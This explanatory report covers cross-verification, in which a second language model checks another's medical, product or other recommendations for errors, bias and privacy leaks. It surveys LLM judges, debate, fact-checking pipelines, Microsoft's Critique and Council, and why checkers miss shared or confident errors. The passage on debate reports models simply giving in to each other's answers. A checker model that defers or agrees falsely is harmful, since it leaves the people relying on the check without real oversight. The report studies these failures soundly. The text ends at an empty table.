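# Using One Language Model to Check Another's Recommendations for Errors, Bias and Privacy Leaks

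## What is cross-verification, and what can be wrong with a recommendation?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, now write advice that people act on, such as a treatment plan, a choice of product or a financial step. This report calls that advice a *recommendation* and the model that writes it the *generator*. Cross-verification means having a different model, the *checker*, look for faults in the recommendation before anyone acts on it. If the checker flags a fault, the recommendation goes back to the generator or on to a person; otherwise it goes through.

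An imaginary clinic uses a language model as an assistant. A woman with chronic kidney disease reports a sore knee after training at her gym, and the assistant recommends ibuprofen. It doesn't refer her to a specialist, though it refers a man whose age, history and symptoms match hers. Then it drafts a note to her gym trainer about which exercises she should avoid, and includes her psychiatric history. These are, in order, a factual error, a bias and a privacy leak, and a checker needs different information to catch each one.

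### What a checker needs to see

The ibuprofen recommendation is the easiest problem to catch. Ibuprofen can reduce blood flow to the kidneys, and doctors generally advise people with chronic kidney disease against it. A checker can test the recommendation against a drug label or a clinical guideline, but only if it also has the woman's diagnosis. Without her record, ibuprofen looks like good advice for a sore knee, even to a checker with extensive medical knowledge.

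In the missing-referral example, every sentence in the woman's plan may be true, and many doctors would treat a sore knee for some weeks before referring anyone to a specialist. The fault appears only when her plan is compared with the man's, so no checker, however capable, can find it by reading recommendations one at a time. The checker needs a second case for comparison. A counterfactual test can supply one by sending the generator the same request twice and changing only the patient's sex. The comparison can show unequal treatment but not which plan is wrong, since the woman may need a referral or the man may not need his.

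The psychiatric history is also true, and it would be appropriate in a letter to a doctor who is choosing her medicines. It is a leak here because the note goes to the trainer. A checker needs to be given the recipient, the purpose of the note and some idea of what the patient agreed to share, because whether sharing information violates privacy depends on who sends what to whom (a view known as contextual integrity). A filter that only searched for sensitive words would block both the letter to the doctor and the note to the trainer.

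A recommendation can also be wrong because of what it includes or what it leaves out. The ibuprofen and the psychiatric detail are errors of commission, because the assistant wrote something it should not have written. The missing referral is an error of omission. A checker can look for errors of commission by going through the text claim by claim. To find an omission, it has to compare the text with some standard of completeness, such as a guideline, a checklist or the original request. An omission can also occur without bias. If the assistant had left a necessary referral out of both patients' plans, comparing the plans would not have revealed the omission, and the checker would have needed the guideline to find it.

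### Recall, precision and false alarms

Recall is the share of real faults that the checker flags. Precision is the share of its flags that point to real faults, and a false alarm is a flag raised where there is no fault. Suppose the clinic's assistant writes 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them faulty, and the checker sorts them like this:

| | Checker flags it | Checker passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
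| Faulty recommendation | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Sound recommendation | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

Recall is 80 out of 100, or 80%. Precision is 80 out of 170, or 47%, so slightly more than half of the flags are false alarms that waste somebody's time. These 90 false alarms affect 10% of the sound recommendations.

Precision depends heavily on how common faults are. If the same checker reviews 1,000 recommendations of which only 10 are faulty, then at the same rates it flags 8 of the faulty ones and 99 of the 990 sound ones, so its precision drops to about 7%. In *LM vs LM*, Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023) had one model cross-examine factual claims and reported precision above 80% with recall above 70%. On one of their question sets, though, ChatGPT's claims were correct only 45.6% of the time. A clinic would be unlikely to deploy an assistant that was wrong that often,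 and if errors were rarer, a larger share of the same examiner's flags would be false alarms.

Recall is harder to measure, because it depends on knowing how many faults the reviewer missed. Researchers often plant faults themselves so that they have a known set to check against. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, used 30 model-written code modules, tutorials and presentation scripts with five planted defects in each. These included factual errors, internal contradictions and missing functions, so the test covered things left out as well as things written wrongly. Planting faults can make measured precision too low, because a real fault that nobody planted is scored as a false alarm when the reviewer finds it.

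Some papers, such as *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025), score a checker on the answers it accepts instead of those it rejects. "Precision" then means the share of accepted answers that are correct, which is 810 out of 830, or 97.6%, in the table. A "false positive" is a wrong answer that the checker accepts. Verifier gain is precision minus the generator's own accuracy, here 97.6% minus 90%, or 7.6 percentage points. It estimates how much more often the answers are right if the generator keeps trying until the checker accepts one.

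### Who does the checking

The easiest way to check a recommendation is to ask the model that wrote it to review it in the same conversation. Fresh-context review uses the same model in a new session, where it can't see the conversation that produced the recommendation. Cross-verification also uses a new session, but with a different model.

A model may be an unreliable checker of its own answer in the same session. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed the same mistake either in the user's message or in the model's own reply and kept everything else identical. Across 14 open models without reasoning training, the rate of reaching the right answer was on average 64.5% lower when the mistake was in the model's own reply. The models had the knowledge to correct these planted mistakes but did not use it. However, when Tsui took mistakes that models had actually made and left uncorrected,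 and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. Moving the text out of the model's own turn therefore removes one obstacle, but probably not the main one. Song's result is compatible with this. Review in a fresh context had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 28.6%, compared with 27.1% for review in the same session, a gap that could easily be chance.

If the model lacks the relevant knowledge or consistently misreads the problem, a new session with the same model will not help, but a different model might. Lu and colleagues tested 37 models on nine sets of mathematical, logical and factual questions. They found that gains were smallest when a model checked its own answers, larger when it checked another model from the same family, and largest when it checked a model from a different family. A program can mark answers to those questions right or wrong,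 but it often cannot do this for a treatment plan.

Cohen and colleagues gave both roles to one model under different prompts, although their paper's title suggests two models. Their method is therefore closer to fresh-context review than to cross-verification. A scheme described in Scientific American's *Can One Chatbot Catch Another’s Lies?* does use a second model, but only to sort the first model's repeated answers to one question by meaning, not to judge whether they are true. Answers that differ widely in meaning suggest that the first model is making things up.

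Unlike a checker working from the text alone, a clinician reviewing the same plan can examine the knee, ask the woman what else she takes, and answer for the decision afterwards. But an assistant can write recommendations far faster than a clinic's staff can reread them, and the main appeal of having a model do the first reading is that it saves staff time.

### From redundant programs to model judges

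Engineers applied the same idea to ordinary software decades ago. In 1978 Chen and Avizienis proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program from one specification, all the versions run on each input, and a majority vote decides the output. With only two versions, a disagreement can't be settled by majority, but it can still trigger an alarm. On the Swedish railways around Gothenburg, two separately written programs controlled the signals, which turned red whenever the programs disagreed. Cross-verification works in much the same way and has the same weakness, since it can't detect an error when both models make the same mistake.

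The protection a second version adds depends on whether the two versions fail independently. If each of two programs fails on one input in a thousand and the failures are unrelated, both fail on one in a million. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a small anti-missile program that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each version had to pass 200 random tests, and then all 27 ran on the same million inputs. Individually, 23 of the versions gave correct results on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and six of those never failed.

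If version $i$ fails on a share $p_i$ of inputs and the failures are independent, the probability that two or more versions fail on the same input is

$$P_{\text{more}} = 1 - \prod_i (1-p_i) - \sum_i p_i \prod_{j \neq i} (1-p_j),$$

that is, one minus the chance that none fails and the chance that exactly one does. With the observed failure rates this predicts about 127 joint failures in a million tests, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) works out. Knight and Leveson counted 1,255. On two of the inputs, eight of the 27 versions failed at once.

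About half of the faults Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. One of these arose in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer handled only one of these cases. The common faults in the preliminary analysis all involved programs from both universities, which is evidence against shared teaching as the cause. Knight and Leveson suggested instead that some parts of a problem may be harder than others and lead different people to make the same mistake.

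The result annoyed advocates of the method. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson later complained of inaccurate statements about their work. Their original conclusion was fairly modest. It covered one application, and it held that several versions may be less reliable than theory predicts, not that they are useless.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. Of 69 programs, 48 passed the entrance test. Two or more of them failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Geometry was again the main cause, because many programs computed the circle that passes through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them. Voting reduced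 the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, but most of that improvement came from the worst cases. The worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst group of three 419 times, while at the 95th percentile the count fell only from 429 to 419. Voting removed the mistakes peculiar to one program but almost none of the common ones. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, similarly found that across 224 programming problems, voting among five programs achieved less than half the gain that would have been possible if failures were independent.

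Using language models to judge text became common in 2023. In March, *Is ChatGPT a Good NLG Evaluator?* reported that ChatGPT's grades for machine-written text mostly correlated well with human grades, though they shifted with the wording of the prompt. In June, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gave the practice its usual name, "LLM-as-a-judge", and its first systematic study. The strongest judge in the study, GPT-4, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another.

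Finding errors in an answer is a different task from choosing the answer people prefer. In the same study, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 judgments on ten mathematics questions. In one case, it could solve the elementary problem when asked separately and went wrong only when the prompt included other models' answers. Adding a reference solution to the prompt cut the failures to 3 in 20. Unlike Knight and Leveson's programs, which never saw each other's output, a checker reads the answer it is checking, so it has one more way to repeat the generator's mistake.

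### The assumption behind the practice

Cross-verification assumes that the checker and the model it checks fail differently. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) describes this assumption as almost never tested. If both models treat ibuprofen as the standard remedy for a sore knee and both overlook the line about kidney disease, the checker raises no flag, and the clinic sees the same result as if the advice were sound. The paper calls this false agreement, meaning that both models accept the same false claim.

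Suppose one model wrongly accepts 10% of false claims and another wrongly accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, both accept 0.5% of false claims. If the worse model also accepts every false claim that the better one accepts, both accept 5%, ten times as many, and the worse model catches none of the better model's mistakes. Each model's accuracy is the same in both cases, so a clinic cannot tell from their accuracy scores how much their errors overlap.

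## How is a check between models carried out?

A check between models can be a single request to a second model or a debate over several rounds. The procedures differ in what the checker receives, whether it writes anything of its own, and who makes the final decision when the models disagree. The clinic's plan for the woman with the sore knee has three faults: the ibuprofen, the missing referral, and the psychiatric history in the note to her trainer. Some procedures would expose all three, but others would confirm one of them as correct.

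### Comparing independent answers

The clinic can send the woman's request and record to a second model without showing it the first plan. The second model writes its own plan, and a person or another model compares the two. If the second plan recommends paracetamol, refers her to a specialist and gives the trainer only a list of exercises, all three faults in the first plan show up as differences. Whoever compares the plans can spot the missing referral without a checklist because the second plan includes it.

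Most differences between two plans are harmless, however, such as when one model suggests ice and the other a knee brace. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), which tests many models on the same software tasks, treats disagreement only as a reason to look closer. The researchers discovered the first faulty code translation they had missed when a second model, which they were trying in order to save money, produced a different result. *Beyond Leaderboards* also treats agreement as weak evidence of correctness, because models share training data and habits.

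A comparison can also go sentence by sentence. In a method from Amazon, described by Goel, Schwartz and Qi (2025), in *Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency*, several models answer reworded versions of the request. A judge model then compares each sentence of the original answer with each of these samples. The pair scores 0 if the sample supports the sentence, 1 if it contradicts it, and 0.5 if the sample doesn't settle the matter. The score of a sentence $b$ is the weighted average

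$$\text{score}(b) = \frac{\sum_j w_j(b)\, s_j(b)}{\sum_j w_j(b)},$$

where $s_j(b)$ is its score against sample $j$ and $w_j(b)$ is how much weight that sample gets.

Suppose ten samples have equal weight. Six contradict the ibuprofen sentence, two support it and two don't mention painkillers, so it scores 0.7. If the clinic sets the threshold at 0.3, a sentence counts as contradicted at 0.7 or above and as accurate at 0.3 or below. One contradicted sentence makes the whole answer count as non-factual. But the calculation uses no outside source of facts, so if seven samples recommended ibuprofen and three objected, the sentence would score 0.3 and pass as accurate.

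In a cheaper version, the second model writes nothing. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) has it read the question and the first model's answer once, while a program records the probability $p_t$ that it assigns to each successive piece of the answer. The result is a perplexity,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_t\right),$$

which is 2 if the checker gives every piece a probability of one half and 100 if it gives every piece one in a hundred. A high value suggests an error. The method is aimed at mistakes the generator makes with confidence, which its own probabilities can't reveal. A clinician would get a number without a reason, though, and unusual wording can raise the number as well as a wrong drug can.

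### Reviewing the finished text

The clinic can instead give the checker the finished plan and ask what is wrong with it. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) divides such a review into four phases. A model produces the text in one session, the user copies out the final version and discards the conversation, a model reviews that version in a new session, and the findings are used to revise it. Song designed this process for fresh-context review, but the steps are the same when a different model does the review.

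Song prompts the reviewer to check for factual errors, internal contradictions, problems in real use, points the reader might misunderstand, and omissions. For each finding, the reviewer gives the location, grounds, error type, severity and a suggested correction. Whoever receives the findings decides what to do with them.

If the checker also has the woman's record, it could catch the ibuprofen under factual accuracy and perhaps the referral under missing content. It might well approve the note to the trainer, because the note is accurate, consistent and easy to understand, and none of the five questions covers whether the recipient should have the information. A clinic would need to add that question, tell the checker who the recipient is, and run the counterfactual test separately.

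A reviewer starts from the generator's answer, so it can make the same mistake, as GPT-4 did on elementary mathematics. A model that writes its own plan before seeing the answer doesn't have this problem.

### Checking claim by claim

A general review of a long plan can miss one wrong sentence, so claim-by-claim checking requires a verdict on every statement. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) divides the work into extracting claims, retrieving evidence, and reaching a verdict with a justification. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) describes a working version in which a model extracts claims from the text a few sentences at a time, a program retrieves the five best pieces of evidence for each claim from Wikipedia, and a model decides whether they support it. A clinic would search drug labels, guidelines and the patient's record instead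 of Wikipedia.

*EvoTrustRAG* (2026) instructs the model to split the text into claims that can be checked separately and that keep its dates, quantities and negations. The model must not add any fact that the answer doesn't contain. That rule stops it from inventing claims, but makes medical advice hard to split properly. "Take ibuprofen for the pain" may become "ibuprofen relieves knee pain", which any drug label supports. The more important claim is that ibuprofen suits this patient, so both the search and the checker have to use the patient's record.

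Some tools mark claims only as true or false, while others, as *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) notes, add a label for insufficient information. How a tool treats undecided claims matters as much as the label. *EvoTrustRAG* counts them against the answer, while *Stick to What You Know* leaves claims marked "not known" out of its scores. Leaving them out is reasonable for comparing models, but a clinic that ignored undecided claims would be sending patients unverified advice.

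The following pseudocode gives undecided claims to a stronger checker and anything still unresolved to a clinician:

```
check(plan, request, record, guidelines):
    findings = empty list

    for each claim in split_into_claims(plan):
        evidence = search(claim, record, guidelines)
        label, quote = checker(claim, record, evidence)

        if label is UNDECIDED:
            evidence = wider_search(claim, record, guidelines)
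            label, quote = stronger_checker(claim, record, evidence)

        if label is not SUPPORTED:
            add (claim, label, quote) to findings

    for each item in required_items(request, record, guidelines):
        if plan does not cover item:
            add (item, MISSING, source of item) to findings

    if findings is empty:
        send plan to patient
    else:
        send plan and findings to clinician
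        clinician approves, corrects or rejects plan
```

For the knee plan, the search should return the kidney warning from the ibuprofen label. The checker then marks the claim as contradicted, and the clinician receives the claim with the warning quoted. The second loop, which looks for omissions, would find the missing referral only if a guideline called for one.

The same procedure would miss the privacy leak in the note to the trainer. The checker would mark the psychiatric history as supported because it is in the woman's record. A clinic needs a separate privacy check for text that goes to other people, however good its fact-checking is.

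### Cross-examination

In *LM vs LM*, Cohen and colleagues adapted cross-examination from the courtroom. The examiner receives a claim without evidence and questions the generator to find contradictions. It asks a set of questions, reads the answers and can ask follow-up questions, up to a limit of five turns. It then judges the claim correct or incorrect. The examiner's conclusion was unclear in 9% to 15% of examinations, and the researchers counted these as rejections.

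One of their examples tests the claim that Hera is the Greek god of marriage. When the examiner asks who the god of marriage is, the generator names Hymenaeus, so the examiner rejects the claim. If a treatment plan gives ibuprofen to a patient with chronic kidney disease, the examiner might ask which painkillers people with that disease should avoid. If the generator lists ibuprofen, it has contradicted its own plan.

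Cross-examination works when the generator has the right knowledge but failed to use it. If it has wrongly learned that ibuprofen is safe for damaged kidneys, it can give wrong answers that are consistent with each other. Cohen and colleagues read 96 examinations and found this pattern in most of the cases where the examiner accepted a false claim. In about 80% of those cases, the generator had answered at least one of the examiner's questions wrongly. The method is also slow. An examination took six or seven questions on average, so a plan with 20 claims would need around 130.

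### Serial chains and Microsoft's Critique

In a serial chain, one model writes a draft and a second improves it before anyone sees it. The second model can send comments back to the first or rewrite the text itself. A rewriting checker might replace the ibuprofen with paracetamol and delete the psychiatric history. The woman would then receive a better plan, but nobody at the clinic would learn that the models had disagreed. The last model in the chain determines the final text, and nothing checks its changes unless the clinic adds another step.

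Microsoft has built a chain of this kind into Researcher, the part of its Copilot assistant that writes long reports from web pages and a company's own files. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), a post on Microsoft's blog, announced it in March under the name Critique. According to Microsoft's support page, OpenAI's GPT writes the draft and Anthropic's Claude reviews it. The reviewer checks whether the sources are reliable, the report covers the request, and each key claim has a precise citation. The announcement says the reviewer should not become a second author, but also that the reviewer produces the improved report, so Critique rewrites drafts as well as checking them.

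The announcement supports Critique with results on *DRACO* (2026), a benchmark from the AI search company Perplexity and academic researchers. It consists of 100 research tasks adapted from requests by Perplexity's users. Each task has about 39 criteria, written by experts with a model's help, and roughly half of them concern factual accuracy. A judge model decides whether a report meets each criterion $i$, which has a weight $w_i$, and the score for the task is

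$$100\% \times \frac{\sum_{i\ \text{met}} w_i}{\sum_{w_i > 0} w_i},$$

limited to the range from 0 to 100%. Negative weights punish faults. Dangerous medical advice can carry a weight of −500, enough to cancel out a large number of correct statements.

Researcher with Critique scored 7.0 points higher than Perplexity's research tool, the best system in the *DRACO* paper. Microsoft also reports this gain as 13.88%, relative to Perplexity's score of 50.4. GPT-5.2, the strictest of the paper's three judges, gave that score. Gemini 3 Pro gave the same system 70.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave it 75.5, so the scores mean little without the name of the judge.

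Microsoft's headline result compares two products that search and write differently, so it can't show how much the second model contributed. A better comparison is with Researcher running on a single model, over which gauravanand reports gains of 3.33 points for breadth and depth of analysis, 3.04 for presentation and 2.58 for factual accuracy. Researcher improved significantly in eight of the ten subject areas.

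Even this comparison doesn't show whether a fresh session of GPT would also have improved the draft, because the single-model version had no second pass. *DRACO* also scores finished reports and doesn't count the errors a reviewer found, missed or introduced. The results are good evidence that Critique makes Researcher's reports somewhat better, but they don't measure Critique's recall or precision.

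### Parallel drafts and Microsoft's Council

In a parallel arrangement, several models write complete drafts at the same time and a final model combines them. Goel and colleagues end their procedure this way. An improver model first corrects only the sentences that the comparison flagged, to avoid changing accurate ones. It then reads the request, the corrected answer and some of the other models' answers, and writes a final version.

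For the woman's knee, the merging model might receive one plan with ibuprofen and another with paracetamol. It could choose correctly, or it could recommend that she start with paracetamol and take ibuprofen if the pain continues, which sounds balanced but is still wrong for her. A clinician who reads only the merged plan would not see that the two original plans conflicted.

Council, which Microsoft announced together with Critique, avoids this by keeping both drafts. GPT and Claude each write a full report on the same question, and a judge model adds a cover letter on where they agree, where they differ and what only one of them found. According to Microsoft's support page, the user then makes the final decision by choosing a report or combining them. Council is therefore closer to a comparison of independent answers than to a merge. The drawback is that the user has two long reports to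 read. The announcement gives no benchmark result for Council.

Both features started as previews for organisations in Microsoft's early-access programme. Administrators must first allow the use of Anthropic's models, which means a second provider handles their organisation's data. Microsoft at first planned to run Critique by default, but in April it changed its notice to administrators, *Auto Critique and Model Council features in Researcher (Frontier program)* (2026), and Critique now runs only when a user selects it. Microsoft's roadmap entries, *Critique in Researcher* (2026) and *Researcher Council* (2026), were last updated in August and list general release for December 2026.

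### Debate before a judge

A debate also begins with two independent answers, but the models then read and criticise each other's. One model defends the ibuprofen as the standard treatment for a sore knee, and the other points to the kidney disease. After a fixed number of rounds, a judge, which may be a person or a third model, reads the exchange and decides. Ideally, the judge can follow an objection it would not have thought of. In another version, the models revise their answers until they agree, without a judge.

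Agreement reached through debate may only mean that one model gave in. Song's *Cross-Context Review* cites an experiment by Choi and colleagues in which models debated with and without labels showing who wrote each answer. Without the labels, the gap between how often one model adopted the other side's answer and how often it kept its own fell from 0.608 to 0.024. A clinic that runs debates should therefore hide which model wrote each plan. Whether debates give more accurate answers than a single good checker is a separate question.

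### What the checker is allowed to see

All of these procedures rely on the checker being independent of the generator, but a checker may be independent in only some respects. Song's *When Does a Second Model Help?* distinguishes four kinds of independence.

*Context independence* means that the checker can't see the conversation that produced the text. If the generator has spent ten messages explaining why ibuprofen is a good choice, a checker that reads them may accept the explanation along with the plan.

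*Temporal independence* means that the checker makes a single pass and has no memory of earlier reviews of the same text. Asking it to review the text again in the same session breaks this condition, and in Song's data such repeat reviews did worse than fresh ones.

*Structural independence* means that the checker isn't subordinate to the generator. A prompt asking it to confirm the senior assistant's plan would invite it to defer. Song describes a pilot with a worker, a verifier and a director, in which the later stages could see the earlier conclusions and simply confirmed them.

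*Model independence* means that the checker is a different model, usually from another developer. Song adds that this doesn't guarantee different training data or unrelated errors. Fresh-context review can have the first three kinds of independence, and only cross-verification adds the fourth. Critique has model independence, but its reviewer works on GPT's draft. In Council, neither report writer starts from the other's text.

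Song separately treats *information restriction*, in which the checker judges the finished text without seeing the original request. This is meant to keep the checker from ticking off a list of requirements and overlooking other problems. In Song's experiment, withholding the request made almost no difference to the strongest checker.

A reviewer can largely understand the code and tutorials in that experiment without seeing the request, but nobody can judge a treatment plan without the patient's diagnosis. A sensible approach is to give the checker the facts about the patient but withhold the generator's reasoning and any earlier verdicts. The checker can look at the reasoning after it has recorded its own findings.

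A different model also has its own gaps in knowledge. By a rough keyword count, Song's cross-model reviewers wrongly claimed that real features or tools did not exist in 136 of their 1,995 false alarms. A medical checker could reject a recently approved drug for the same reason, so it should have a current drug list to consult before flagging a drug as non-existent.

### Flagging, rewriting and settling disagreements

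A checker that may only flag problems doesn't change the plan, so someone has to act on its flags. If the generator does this, the result depends on how readily it acts on them. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, tested this on 100 problems. When a model reviewed its own work, it wrongly rejected 18 correct answers. The generator ignored 15 of these rejections, and those answers stayed correct, but it acted on the other three and made all three answers wrong. Self-review looked fairly harmless in this test only because the generator mostly ignored it.

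A stronger checker from a different model family did much better, raising the share of correct answers from 52% to 64% without making any correct answer wrong. This was a small pilot with one generator, as Tanveer acknowledges, but it shows why a clinic should record what happens after each flag. Final accuracy alone would not show how well the checker found errors or how often the generator failed to correct the ones it flagged.

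If the checker may rewrite a recommendation, the clinic can limit what it changes. In *Compile, Don't Memorize* (2026), a correction starts only after automatic checks have found at least two violations, and the correcting model may make only minimal local edits. The system keeps the corrected version unless it is empty. The paper concludes that the correction step can never silently break a good answer, but that doesn't follow, because an edit can be wrong without being empty. The two-violation rule would also be dangerous in medicine. It protects against a single mistaken flag, but the kidney warning would also be a single flag, so the ibuprofen recommendation would not be corrected.

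When the assistant and the checker disagree, some systems ask a third model to decide. *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (Ekekezie, 2026) uses a dosing example to show how this can go wrong. A patient takes 20 mg of a drug, up from 15 mg. The assistant proposes 25 mg and says to return to 20 mg if side effects occur. The checker sees "Previous Dose: 15mg" in the record and flags the 20 mg as an error. The assistant is right, because 20 mg is the dose before the proposed increase.

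Ekekezie wrote ten such scenarios in three versions each and asked six models whether the checker's flag was correct. Each model's score was the average of how often it accepted correct flags and how often it rejected wrong ones, so a model that always sided with the checker would score 0.5. GPT-5.2 scored 0.156 with reasoning off and 0.942 at its highest reasoning setting, while Gemini 3 Pro stayed above 0.94 at every setting. A third model can therefore settle this kind of dispute well, but a poorly chosen model or setting can do worse than random guessing. It also helps to remove the ambiguity at the start, for example by writing "the dose before this change" instead of "the previous dose".

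Where evidence exists, it settles a disagreement better than another opinion does. *Beyond Leaderboards* uses verified outcomes to do this. For the ibuprofen, the clinic can rely on the kidney warning on the drug label. The referral is harder to settle because a guideline may leave the choice between referring and waiting to the doctor's judgment. Then the clinician should read both models' plans and examine the woman's knee.

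## How many factual errors does a second model find?

A second model costs money, so the clinic should first find out how many errors it could catch using the generator alone. The usual method is to ask the generator the same question several times and look for conflicting answers.

### Asking the same model again

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this idea into a score. Their method, the one that Scientific American reported on, puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. If group $i$ holds a share $p_i$ of the answers, the semantic entropy is

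$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i.$$

Suppose the clinic asks ten times which painkiller suits the woman with the sore knee. Five answers recommend paracetamol, three ibuprofen and two naproxen. With natural logarithms, the three groups contribute 0.35, 0.36 and 0.32, for a total entropy of about 1.03 nats. Ten different answers would give 2.30, the highest possible score. If all ten answers recommend ibuprofen, there is one group with $p = 1$, and the entropy is 0 because $\log 1 = 0$. Ten correct answers would also score 0, so the score can't distinguish this wrong plan from a right one.

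Researchers usually grade such scores by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790 across 30 combinations of models and question sets, against 0.691 for a simpler entropy measure that ignores meaning. Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, a model may name the right protein variant as the target of the cancer drug sotorasib on one try and a similar but wrong one on the next. They say the score does not help when a model is consistently wrong, for instance because it has learned a common misconception.

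In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested how well semantic entropy detects errors that a model repeats. They counted an error as consistent if the model's main answer and 15 further samples all meant the same wrong thing. Across four models and two question sets, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on consistent ones. A value below 0.5 means that wrong answers tended to look safer than right ones, which can happen because right answers sometimes vary and consistent errors, by definition, never do. Larger models made far fewer of the varying errors but about as many consistent ones, so if a clinic uses a better generator, resampling may miss a larger share of the remaining errors.

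*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) links confident errors to the training that turns a raw text predictor into a chat assistant. On 22,267 factual questions, five assistants gave wrong answers with a probability of at least 0.95 10 to 35 times as often as the raw predictors they were built from. For two of the assistants, the researchers tested whether drawing ten samples per question could distinguish 500 confident errors from 500 confident correct answers. The AUROC was 0.535 for Mistral-7B and 0.516 for Qwen3-8B, barely better than guessing. At an ordinary sampling temperature, about 70% of the confident errors came back unchanged, and the correct answer appeared in only 6% to 7% of the new samples.

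Both models are small, and only 11% and 13% of their mistakes were confident errors, so resampling can still help with the rest. Huang and colleagues also report an AUROC of 0.51 for semantic entropy in chat assistants generally. That figure probably applies only to confident answers, since Farquhar and colleagues also tested chat models and got 0.78 to 0.81.

One mistake in a treatment plan can lead to others. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) compared the first unsupported claim in a run with those that immediately followed it, using text from four small Qwen models. There were nearly four times as many of the later claims, and their semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower. Once a plan states that the woman's kidneys are healthy, ibuprofen follows naturally and the model no longer appears uncertain. If resampling flags one claim, the clinic should also check the claims that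 come after it.

Combining more signals from the same model helps somewhat. *BEACON* (Bera, Ali and colleagues, 2026) trained a classifier on 31 measurements, including whether an answer changes when the question is reworded or when the model reasons step by step first. All the measurements came from Mistral-7B, although the paper's title includes the term "cross-model". The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.81 on seven pooled question sets, against 0.60 for semantic entropy alone. That probably overstates its performance, since it scored between 0.54 and 0.75 within single question sets. Smaller training sets may explain some of the drop, but the share of wrong answers also ranged from 27% to 85% across sets, so part of the pooled score may come from recognising which set a question belongs to.

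### Adding a second model's reaction

Consistent errors are often peculiar to one model. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B was consistently wrong, Tan and colleagues found that only 9.6% led Llama-3.1-70B to repeat the same error consistently. They therefore had a second model read the first model's answer and trained a small classifier, called a probe, on the second model's internal activity. They then mixed its score with that of a probe on the first model. For consistent errors by Qwen2.5-7B on science questions, the first model's own probe had an AUROC of 0.825. Adding a second model raised it as follows:

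| Second model | Family | Combined AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | same | 0.836 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | different | 0.845 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | same | 0.869 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | different | 0.879 |

In this test, the checker's size mattered more than its family. Replacing a model of 3 billion parameters with one of about 70 billion added more than 0.03, while choosing a different family added about 0.01 at either size.

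A clinic that uses commercial models usually can't see their internal activity, but it can compare their answers. *Verify when Uncertain* (2025) averages how much the generator's answers disagree with one another and how much they disagree with a second model's answers. It finds that existing methods that check one model's answers against each other are already close to the best such methods can do, and that adding a second model's answers allows further improvement. The sentence-by-sentence comparison by Goel and colleagues raised F1 by 6% to 39% over existing methods on FELM, a set of model-written answers with labelled errors.

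In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, the second model's perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.73 on multiple-choice exam questions, compared with 0.59 for the generator's own uncertainty. This is a useful gain from having the second model read the answer once, but a wrong answer still looks less suspicious than a right one about a quarter of the time.

The benefit also depends on which model generates the recommendations. *The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A et al., 2026) used agreement between samples to detect errors in four models. The share of cases in which this method worked poorly ranged from 16% to 77%, and the same question was often easy to check in one model and hard in another. A clinic can't assume that a detection rate measured on one model will hold for the model it uses.

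Researchers disagree about whether a trained detector can be reused across models. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), probes worked almost as well on text from other models as on text from their own, with scores typically within 0.02 to 0.04. *CHORD* (2026), however, starts from the observation that detectors trained on one model often fail on another. Both may be right. A probe can stay attached to its own model while that model processes another's text, much like ordinary cross-verification. Moving the probe to a model with different internal activity is probably harder.

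### Song's experiment with planted errors

Song had models read finished texts and list the errors, which is more useful to a clinician than a suspicion score because it shows what to correct. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 texts and, in separate sessions, planted 150 errors in them. Four of the ten review conditions used Claude. The other six used GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash, each with and without the original request. Song ran every condition three times on every text, for a total of 900 sessions, and later excluded 14 failed sessions and 30 with unreliable records. A program matched the findings to the planted errors by location and keywords.

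| Reviewer | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
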